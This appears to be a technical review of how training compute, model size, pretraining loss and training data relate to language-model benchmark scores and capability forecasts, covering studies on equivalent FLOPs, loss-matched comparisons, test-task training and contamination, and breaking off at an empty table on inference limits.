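Ruan and colleagues express capability in "equivalent FLOPs", a unit that is easy to mistake for training compute. A model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs are the amount of compute that the Llama 2 family would need to match it. To calculate this, they combine the model's components into a single capability figure P for the target task. They then fit a straight line, P = w log C + b, to the Llama 2 models and solve it for compute:

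log equivalent FLOPs = (P − b) / w

A simplified version with MMLU as the only benchmark shows how this works. The largest Llama 2 model took ten times as much compute as the smallest and scored 69.8% instead of 43.8%, a gain of 26 points. Qwen1.5-7B scored 62.0%, which is 18.2 points above the smallest Llama 2 model, or 0.70 of that gain. Since 10 to the power of 0.70 is about 5, Llama 2 would need about five times the compute of its smallest model to match Qwen1.5-7B.

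| Model | MMLU score | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.8% | 8.4 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.0% | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | 30.9% | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²² |

The last column contains no information about a model's own training. It is the score column converted to different units, like a temperature converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Anyone can calculate it for a model whose compute is secret, and two models with the same scores always have the same equivalent FLOPs. A forecaster who treats a high score and a high equivalent-FLOP figure as two pieces of evidence is counting the same evidence twice. Regression software would detect the problem, because it cannot find separate weights for two predictors when one is a unit conversion of the other, but a person combining likelihood ratios by hand would get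 no such warning.

The gap between equivalent and actual compute, however, adds new information. Qwen1.5-7B performed like a Llama 2 model trained with 2.5 times as much compute, while BLOOM performed like one trained with about a fourteenth as much. A large positive gap could mean that the developer used good data and efficient methods, or that the score overstates the model's ability. The joint formula in the simple model used a similar comparison.

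The size of the gap also depends on the reference family. The Llama 2 line is based on only three models, and a family that gained more or less from extra compute would give different figures for every model in the table.

### Compute as a route to a missing score

For a model that has no scores yet, a forecaster can use the inputs to predict the scores or the skills behind them.

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, developed a scaling law of this kind for predicting how well a large model will do when only smaller members of its family exist. They assume that a few latent skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine performance on all benchmarks. With N for the number of parameters and T for the number of training tokens, each skill is

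skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log T + β₃ log N log T

The constant α differs between families and measures how efficiently a family turns its inputs into that skill. The β values are assumed to be the same for all families. This is stricter than observational scaling laws, where families can also differ in how much they gain from additional compute, but it means that a single tested model is enough to estimate α for a new family.

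Suppose that a skill rises by 0.5 in every family when compute rises tenfold. Two developers each test a small model trained with the same compute, and the models have skill levels of 1.0 and 0.6. The forecasts for models with ten times the compute are then 1.5 and 1.1. The small models' scores show how good each recipe is, and the large models' inputs add separate information about how far each developer intends to scale it.

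*Sloth* also allows models trained with the same compute to differ in skill. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate, and so does training one with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. A law based on compute alone would give both models the same forecast if they belonged to one family. Polo and colleagues found some evidence that the benefit of more parameters depends on the amount of data, and a law based on compute alone cannot represent that dependence.

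The study collected data on 30 model families and 12 benchmarks and tested the method on one family at a time. The method's average errors were similar to or lower than those of a comparison method that used model size and training tokens. This result supports the idea that inputs such as model size and training data affect scores on many benchmarks through a few shared skills. But the forecasts used no scores from the large model being predicted, so the test doesn't show whether that model's size would add information once its benchmark scores were known.

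Pimpale and colleagues compared direct forecasts with two-step ones for "frontier" models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten. The two-step forecasts used either Elo ratings or the first principal component as the intermediate step.

| Intermediate step | Error starting from log compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
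| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best forecast used release date to predict the first component, then used that component to predict the benchmark score. The second step makes better use of older models, because it can be fitted to all of them, whereas a forecast straight from release date to benchmark score can be fitted only to the few on the frontier. The extra step adds no evidence about the new model, since both forecasts start from the same date.

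Release date was the worst predictor when Pimpale and colleagues tested all models directly, but here it mostly did better than compute. They suggest that the date reflects both better algorithms and more compute, especially at the frontier. However, there are so few frontier models that some of these differences may be due to chance, and the very large error for compute with Elo ratings is a reason to treat the whole table with caution.

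They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast AI agents' scores on three tests in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, they predicted 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best available tools. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills and is the closest of the three to a dangerous-capability test, they predicted 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they predicted 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

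Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That is about six points below the higher forecast for January, a smaller error than the 9.5 points typical of this method in the backtest. The result is some evidence for forecasting through a general capability measure, but it is not evidence about whether compute improves predictions, because the forecast did not use compute.

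Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how much pretraining compute helps when a forecaster has no other information. They used thousands of open models and six benchmarks to estimate, for each level of compute, a score that 98% of models would not exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The share of later models below the limit differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points when the limit rose with compute, and by 3.6 points when it was the same for all levels of compute. Including compute also led to a 21% reduction in a second measure of error, which penalises a limit for being too high as well as too low.

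Compute helps predict the best results that developers achieve, but the competing forecast here used no information about individual models. Beating that forecast is much easier than improving on one that already uses each model's scores.

### Compute added to scores

To test directly whether compute or model size improves a forecast, researchers can fit two forecasts to the same AI models, one using benchmark scores alone and the other using the same scores plus compute or size. They then compare the two forecasts' errors on models that were not used to fit either one. The reduction in error is the incremental value of the added input. Statisticians call the two forecasts nested because giving the added input a weight of zero turns the larger forecast into the smaller one.

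Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*. They borrowed a technique that film recommendation websites use to predict a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes, without using facts such as anyone's age or the film's director. In the same way, they predicted a model's score on a task from its other scores and the scores of other models. Their table of scores covered 72 models and 29 tasks, with 56% of the entries filled in.

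Predictions based on scores alone gave a model's exact rank 45% of the time and came within two places 84% of the time. The predictions became more accurate when they also used 12 facts about each model, including measures of its scale, and four about each task, such as the ability it was meant to test.

This is evidence that background facts can improve a forecast from scores, but it does not isolate the effect of compute or size. The researchers added facts about the tasks and the models together, and the task facts could help on their own. They also held out individual scores rather than whole models, so most of their predictions were for models that already had other scores in the table. Predicting those scores is easier than forecasting a new model's results.

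Their data also left more room for compute and model size to improve predictions than a careful forecaster's data might, because these inputs should help most when scores are noisy and each model has few of them. They took scores from papers, technical reports and leaderboards, and found that the same model's score on the same task could differ between sources by up to 10 percentage points. Some models had scores on only a few of the tasks.

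Kearns instead built model size into the estimate of capability. In his "structured capabilities" model, log parameter count influences several latent capabilities, and these produce the scores, along with errors specific to each task. This matches the diagram C → θ → B, with size in place of compute. Unlike the method of Ruan and colleagues, Kearns's model allows for measurement error.

In the main test, Kearns removed one of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and repeated this for every task. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how the removed task depended on the capabilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. For comparison, he also made the predictions from principal components and from parameter count alone. He measured errors on a transformed scale, so they are not comparable with Pimpale and colleagues' errors.

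| Method | Average squared error, lower 80% | Average squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities, including size | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Predictions from model size alone were far less accurate than those from either method based on scores. On the top models, the structured model's average error was 22% lower than that of principal components, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, which makes a difference hard to detect when some tasks are much harder to predict than others. Comparing the methods task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is also not significant. One task, on working out when events could have happened, accounts for about 70% of the gap. Without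 it, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

Even a significant difference would not have shown that size helps, because the two methods differ in at least three ways. Kearns calculated the principal components from the raw scores alone, whereas the structured model includes size, allows for measurement error, and uses scores he had transformed to fit an S-shaped relationship. To isolate the contribution of size, he would have needed to run the structured model without size on the same prediction task.

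Under the simple model, this contribution would be small. With an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, 18 tasks together would have a reliability of about 0.97 as a measure of a single shared ability. If that ability correlated at 0.7 with log size, adding size would reduce its unexplained variance by only about 3%. A difference of 22% would therefore have to come mostly from the other changes, or from chance. This calculation leaves out skills that the 18 tasks don't measure, which could make size more useful.

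In a separate analysis, Kearns compared how well versions with and without size described the existing scores, but not how well they predicted new ones. On the transformed scores, adding size improved two statistics that balance fit against complexity and slightly worsened several measures of overall fit. The improvement is unsurprising, since larger models tend to score higher, and it does not show that size would help predict a missing score for a model with 18 known scores.

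He also argues that the dominant general factor in earlier studies is mostly a proxy for model size. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared in the standard factor analysis but 41% in the structured model, and he attributes the drop to including size, which he takes as evidence that the general factor is illusory. But the largest factor also accounted for 41% in the version that used the transformed scores without size, so the drop seems to come from the transformation. The factor's correlation with size also cannot show that it merely measures size, because a measure of general capability should be correlated with size if size makes models more capable in general. More than half of the factor's variance was unrelated to size.

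Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that only the first of their three principal components clearly rose with pretraining compute. If the same is true of other benchmarks, compute can help correct errors in a measure of general capability but is little help in predicting the narrower abilities that the other components represent. A forecaster whose target depended heavily on programming, for instance, would probably gain more from a second programming test than from compute figures.

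A clean test would also need many models, because noise in the target task can hide a small improvement. The table shows how many held-out models a researcher would need under the simple model with a reliability of 0.8, even if they already knew the correct weights. With that many, the improvement from adding compute would typically be two standard errors above zero.

| Variance of the noise in the target | Squared error, score only | Squared error, score and compute | Held-out models needed |
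|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.268 | about 140 |
| 1.0 | 1.200 | 1.168 | about 590 |

Ruan and colleagues had 30 held-out models and later another 20, and Pimpale and colleagues had 38 models in total. With so few models, if either group had added compute to the scores and found no improvement, that would have been weak evidence that compute adds nothing. Models from the same family also tend to share errors, so a real test would need more models than if their errors were independent.

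Kearns's data come closest to being large enough to test whether model size improves predictions. The top 20% of his 4,395 models contains 879, although the models on the leaderboard share only 64 architectures.

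## Does pretraining loss absorb the effects of parameters and training data?

Pretraining loss absorbs most of the effect of model size and the amount of training data when models learn from the same text. It does not absorb the effect of the kind of text or of any training after pretraining.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A model with a loss of 2.2 typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻²·², or about 11%, and a model with a loss of 2.0 gives it about 14%.

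Loss allows a cleaner test of screening off than public benchmarks do. Researchers average it over millions of tokens, so it has little of the random error that can give compute a positive weight in a forecast that already includes a benchmark score. They can also train models of several sizes on the same text and compare them at the points where their losses match, whereas size, data and methods all vary together among public models.

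Matching is possible because a developer can make up for a smaller model with more data. Suppose that

loss = 1.6 + 0.4/√N + 0.4/√T

where N is billions of parameters and T is trillions of training tokens. This has the same shape as the formulas that researchers fit, with invented numbers. A model with 1 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens then has a loss of 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.2. So does a model with 16 billion parameters and 0.64 trillion tokens (1.6 + 0.1 + 0.5), although training it takes 2.6 times as much compute. If loss screens off the inputs, the two models should do equally well on any task.

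### Models of different sizes with equal loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran this comparison with one body of text (four parts English to one part Chinese), one architecture and one tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a saved copy (checkpoint) of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. The tests used 12 benchmarks, which covered six kinds of task in each language.

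In a plot of scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, the correlation between loss and score for the three large models was between −0.963 and −0.994. A straight line based on loss therefore left 1% to 7% of the variation in scores unexplained, and model size could have accounted for at most that remainder.

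The correlations were weaker, from −0.83 to −0.90, on the four hardest benchmarks: MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, and the GSM8K math word problems in English and Chinese. Much of the difference arises because models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 and only then began to improve. A straight line fits that curve badly even if models of every size follow it. The 28 smaller models provide little evidence on these four benchmarks, because nearly all of them were guessing, and models that guess get similar scores whatever their size.

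Because of the threshold, a capability can be unpredictable even if model size and training data have no effect on it beyond their effect on loss. A developer whose models all have losses above 2.2 may learn from them that size doesn't matter at a given loss, but can't learn how well a model with a loss of 1.9 will do on MMLU.

As an outside check, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the published charts for LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta. On six tasks, models with 7 to 65 billion parameters mostly followed one curve relating loss to score. However, during roughly the first 10% of its training, the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing in the published charts could explain this, but they had no checkpoints to test the idea.

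These comparisons cover a very wide range of ability, from barely trained models to finished ones. That range matters here, as it does for a benchmark's reliability, because a small effect of model size that loss doesn't capture would be more important among models with nearly the same loss.

### Equal loss with different results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found such leftover effects in artificial conditions. They generated text from processes with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They then trained models to fill in hidden words until the loss was close to that minimum. To measure what a model had learned, they fitted a simple classifier to its internal representations of each sentence.

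At almost the same loss, larger models outperformed smaller ones by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of generated text. Results also kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. A comparison on one kind of text shows that the training method mattered too.

| Model | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
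| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two losses differ by 0.002, which might matter so close to the minimum possible loss. But the table of exact probabilities had a perfect loss and the worst results, so better predictions cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues propose that the randomness in ordinary training moves a model among equally good solutions, towards those where small changes to the parameters do the least harm. They proved a version of this under simplifying assumptions, and found that models at these less sensitive solutions did better on later tasks. Larger models have more such solutions available.

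Once loss reaches its floor, it can't measure further improvement, just as a benchmark can't once every model scores 100%. Liu and colleagues noted that reaching the floor on real large-scale text was too expensive at the time, so their results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. Their results still show that loss measures how good a model's predictions are, not everything the model has learned in order to make them. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller models with similar losses, and in which deep, narrow networks outperformed shallow, wide ones.

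### How training data shifts the relation

Different training data can produce much larger gaps. Researchers study them through loss-to-loss relations, which show how a model's loss on one body of text is related to its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each training recipe, the points followed a curve of the form

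task loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that the recipe can reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. Making a model larger or training it for longer moved it along its curve. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see what would move models onto a different curve. Model size, the length of text that a model could take in at once, and the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect. Changing the tokeniser had a small effect, as did replacing Llama's architecture with Mamba's, which works on quite different principles. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially.

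The table shows six of their models. Each has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, so all six used about the same compute.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
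| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

With the data held constant, changing the architecture changed the benchmark loss by at most 0.16. But the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the one trained on C4, a broader collection of web text, differ by 0.87 in benchmark loss and only 0.02 in loss on general text. A forecaster could not predict the benchmark difference from the two models' compute, parameter counts, token counts and average losses. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest general-text losses of the six, but do much worse on the benchmarks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

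The advantage of FineWeb-Edu over C4 as training data depends on the task, so no single correction for data quality would remove the problem. About two thirds of the gap between the Mamba models trained on the two datasets comes from MMLU, and the C4 model had the lower loss on two tests of everyday common sense.

Architecture may matter more in designs that these experiments did not cover. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that one discrepancy in their results arose because a model's first and last layers shared parameters. They also cite a training method that adds layers as training proceeds and changes the accuracy a model reaches at a given loss.

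A later experiment supports the distinction between architecture and data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 134 million parameters, using two designs that differed in where they placed the normalisation layers, which keep signals inside the network at a stable scale. On several easy benchmarks, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both designs. The researchers conclude that models with equal loss have similar capability when they are pretrained on the same data, but that changing the data breaks this relationship.

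Even with suitable data, the relation between loss and task performance is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. A poor linear fit does not itself show that model size or training data matters at a given loss, since models of every size could follow the same irregular curve. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend, which is a more serious problem for forecasters.

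### Two-step prediction and its errors

Before training a model, a developer can predict its loss from its planned size and amount of training data, then predict its accuracy from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* with a "ladder" of 16 small models. They trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four different amounts of data per size. They then used the ladder to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

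Their formula for the first step was

task loss = A/N^α + B/T^β + E

where task loss is the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. This is closer to the target than the average loss on general text. In the second step they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy, using one curve per benchmark for all model sizes.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy when the true loss is known | Error in accuracy when predicted from inputs |
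|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

These errors are percentages of the true values for the 7-billion-parameter model. The third column tests screening off, because the curve came only from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. If larger models were much more accurate at a given task loss, the curve would have predicted their accuracy poorly. Its average error was 3.7% for this model and 3.5% for the larger one, which had ten times as many parameters as the largest model in the ladder.

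The last column shows how errors in predicted loss carry over to accuracy. To a first approximation,

final error = (slope of the curve × error in loss) + error of the curve itself

The two parts can cancel or add up, and they must have partly cancelled for Social IQa. The slope matters most. If accuracy rises from 25% to 100% along an S-shaped curve with a steepness constant of 6, an error of 0.05 in loss changes the predicted accuracy by 5.6 percentage points at the middle of the curve, but by only 1.1 points when the model is 95% of the way up. In the table, an 11.7% error in loss shifted the CommonsenseQA prediction by at most about 5%, while a 7.0% error shifted the ARC-Challenge prediction by at least 9%.

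The forecasts from inputs were off by about 4 percentage points of accuracy on average, and by less than 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks whose results fluctuated more between checkpoints.

The second step has another weakness, which Schaeffer and colleagues identified: a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 10%. If the most likely wrong answer gets 5% from the first model and 12% from the second, the first is marked right and the second wrong, although their losses on the right answer are equal. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the researchers divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options,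 the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%.

Errors in the first step often come from the small models, which are especially sensitive to training settings. In small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues found no usable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. They needed 256 to find an accurate one. Even with good settings, curves fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged widely for larger models.

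van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed how badly a two-step forecast can fail on a hard task. They used Delphi, a ladder of models trained with up to 10²³ FLOP, the largest of which solves about 26% of GSM8K's problems. When they fitted both steps to the smaller models, the forecast for the largest was almost zero, and the errors were 16 to 24 percentage points. The small models solved hardly any problems, so their results could not show where the curve would start to rise. Adding eleven stronger models from elsewhere fixed the curve, but the largest Delphi model was close to its steepest part, where slight errors in predicted loss became large errors in accuracy. A developer at the frontier would have no stronger models to add.

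The alternative was to give the small models hints and measure how accuracy rose with the amount of help. When the hints came from a stronger model, results from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the largest model's accuracy to within 3 points.

It may also be possible to predict accuracy directly from model size and training data, without using loss. Bhagia and colleagues had errors of more than 30 points when they tried this. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a direct law is simpler and more accurate than two-step methods. The law relates the logarithm of accuracy to compute by a power law when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, and an extended version covers other ratios. Much of the error in Bhagia and colleagues' direct predictions may therefore come from their choice of formula.

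Either way, the forecast depends only on the inputs. A loss measured after training adds new evidence because it also reflects how well the training went.

### When loss is enough

A forecaster can ignore parameter count and token count if the models being compared were pretrained on the same mixture of text, their losses were measured on the same test text, and those losses are well above the lowest achievable loss. The models should also have similar architectures and the same post-training (any training after pretraining, such as practice on worked examples or rewards for correct answers).

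Models from different developers rarely meet these conditions. Each developer uses its own data, and a loss of 2.0 on computer code is not comparable to a loss of 2.0 on news articles. Tokenisers also differ, and one that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, and they can test every open model on the same text. But the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models had almost equal losses on the same general text and still scored differently on the benchmarks. Outsiders may have no loss figure for closed models.

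A large change in a model's loss on a narrow subject can also barely affect its average loss. If one token in 10,000 concerns one kind of laboratory work, and a model's loss on those tokens rises by 2, its overall loss rises by only 0.0002. Two developers who treat such text differently, for example because one removes hazardous material, could therefore report the same loss for models with very different dangerous capabilities.

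Measuring loss on more relevant text can improve predictions of benchmark scores. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measured a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on reasoning written by a leading model, giving more weight to the tokens that the leading model was most confident about. This loss predicted the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, with average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The small model's own accuracy predicted those scores poorly, and on one mathematics benchmark it moved in the wrong direction. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because it compared large and small models at the same stages of training on the same data. A relation fitted on one dataset also held on a second with low error, but the researchers had the resources for only one such trial.

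Post-training can make two products built from the same pretrained model score differently. Their parameter count, pretraining data and pretraining loss are identical, so none of these can explain the difference. Koh and colleagues could still predict scores after a short round of training on worked examples, but they gave every checkpoint of the large model the same training. Across finished model families, van Adrichem and colleagues found that loss on worked solutions tracked model size much less closely than it did in Delphi, and they judged the two-step method infeasible for those families. When post-training supplies much of a model's ability, a forecaster needs tests of the finished model, even if the developer measured its loss accurately before post-training.

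## What can training inputs reveal that benchmark scores miss?

Training inputs can help a forecaster notice that a benchmark score overstates a model's ability, understates it, or leaves out the skill that matters. These faults can arise because the developer trained the model for that type of test, the questions were too easy, or the evaluator stopped the model too soon. Adding more questions does little to fix them, although it does reduce random measurement error, which also gives compute some weight in a forecast. The useful input may be compute, the date when the training data ended, or what the developer removed from the data.

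### Practice for the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar tasks, without using any of the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Qwen's developers, for example, included instructions and answers in the pretraining data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixture partly based on how it affected benchmark results.

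The study covered 56 base models (models without any later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). They had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Technical reports began to mention these practices in late 2023, so the researchers compared models trained before and after November 2023. For each benchmark they fitted

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + g × new

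Here "chance" is the score from guessing, c is the level of log compute at which scores start to rise, and α is how fast they rise after that. The variable "new" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so g is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same task data before testing them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. On both benchmarks, g became small and was no longer statistically significant.

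Two further experiments support the idea that the newer models led because they had been trained more on the task. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data. The copies then outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when the copies and the originals were given the same further fine-tuning.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. Evaluators normally score ARC and HellaSwag by taking the answer to which a model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers scored MMLU by answer probabilities instead, the lead there disappeared. Practice at multiple-choice tests would explain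 this pattern more easily than memorised questions would.

After the shared fine-tuning, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. Before the fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than chance, while the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly superior. Afterwards, the two families followed similar trends with compute. A forecaster could have used compute, but not the original scores, to tell a large Pythia model from a small one.

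Among the older models, log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. The studies in which benchmark scores predicted results much better than compute mostly predicted models' scores on other benchmarks without further training, and practice could raise both sets of scores. Compute is more useful for predicting what a model could do if someone trained it further for a task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues similarly found that base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less, but that the best results developers achieved after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

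Practice can also produce real ability. Training on many maths problems makes a model better at solving them, so the 19-point lead on GSM8K was real. Whether a score is inflated depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Skill at multiple-choice questions will raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology without making the model more useful to anyone in a laboratory.

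Knowing a model's training compute also doesn't reveal why it scores unusually well for its size. The developer may have prepared it for the test or found a better way to train it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such preparation may be the main reason some model families seem to get more capability from their compute. In their data, it accounted for most, but not all, of the apparent progress since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute.

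An evaluator can answer the question directly by fine-tuning every model on the same data. This takes computing time, though, and suitable data may not exist. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator might have to assemble hazardous training material.

### Leaked questions

Contamination is a different problem, in which a benchmark's questions end up in the training data. A model can then answer them correctly from memory. The training data's cutoff date can rule this out if the questions were first published after it.

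*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) used this kind of reasoning to check WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge related to weapons. The researchers gave three models the answer options without the questions. The models got between 50% and 55% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. One of them, Llama 3.3, was included because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out. It scored highest, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation. The options themselves gave clues, since always choosing the longest one scored 46%.

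Developers often do not say what is in their training data or when it ends. In that case a forecaster can use release dates. Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, by comparing it with MATH-500, an older benchmark that existed before any of the models they studied. They fitted

logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × later

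where "later" is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when AIME 2025 appeared, and 0 for the rest. If the questions had leaked into the later models' training data, those models should do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores would predict, and γ should be positive. In a sample of 90 models it was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The result gives no clear sign of contamination, though it leaves room for a modest amount.

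The equation assumes that both scores rise with compute along S-shaped curves, so the logit of one is roughly a linear function of the logit of the other. It uses the older benchmark score instead of compute figures, which probably works better because the score also reflects improvements in training methods.

Forecasters who are suspicious of any model that scores far above what its compute would predict would often be wrong about mathematics, where a new model's high score may just be the product of better training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that the limit on scores at a given level of compute was fairly stable over time on four of their six benchmarks, but kept rising on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

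### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model with capability θ gets each one right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᶿ). One more correct answer would raise the estimate of θ by only 0.02 for a model of average capability (θ = 0), which would get about 50 right, but by 0.35 for a model with 98 right, from 1.95 to 2.30. A lucky guess therefore changes the estimate much more near the top of the scale, and any other evidence about the model also matters much more there.

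Suppose two models both get 98 right. The first model's log compute is one standard deviation above average, and the second's is three. If log compute has a correlation of 0.7 with capability, as in the earlier examples, Bayes' rule gives best estimates of 1.80 and 2.06 for their capability, θ. On a harder test, where a model with θ = 2 gets half the questions right, the first model should score about 40% and the second about 53%. If both had got 50 right on the original test, the same difference in compute would have separated their estimates by only 0.03.

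This calculation relies on compute having the same relation to capability among the top models as among the rest. The relation may be weaker among the top models, or differ between subjects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the score that only 2% of models with 13 billion parameters would exceed. By the latest period in their data, that score had reached 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. So a 13-billion-parameter model and a much larger one could both score near the maximum on the maths test, while larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro.

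A forecaster with only the maths scores could guess from parameter count that the larger model knew more, but would have little need to guess if the MMLU-Pro scores were also available. Similarly, in the invented example, compute would have almost no weight if both models took the harder test.

### Models that run out of time

A low score can mean that a model couldn't do the task, or that the evaluator didn't let it work for long enough. Evaluators usually limit inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer, by setting a maximum number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits on seven benchmarks. They also let models summarise their earlier work when it became too long, and submit new answers after a first attempt. The table shows the average gains for six leading models on the five benchmarks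 outside cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
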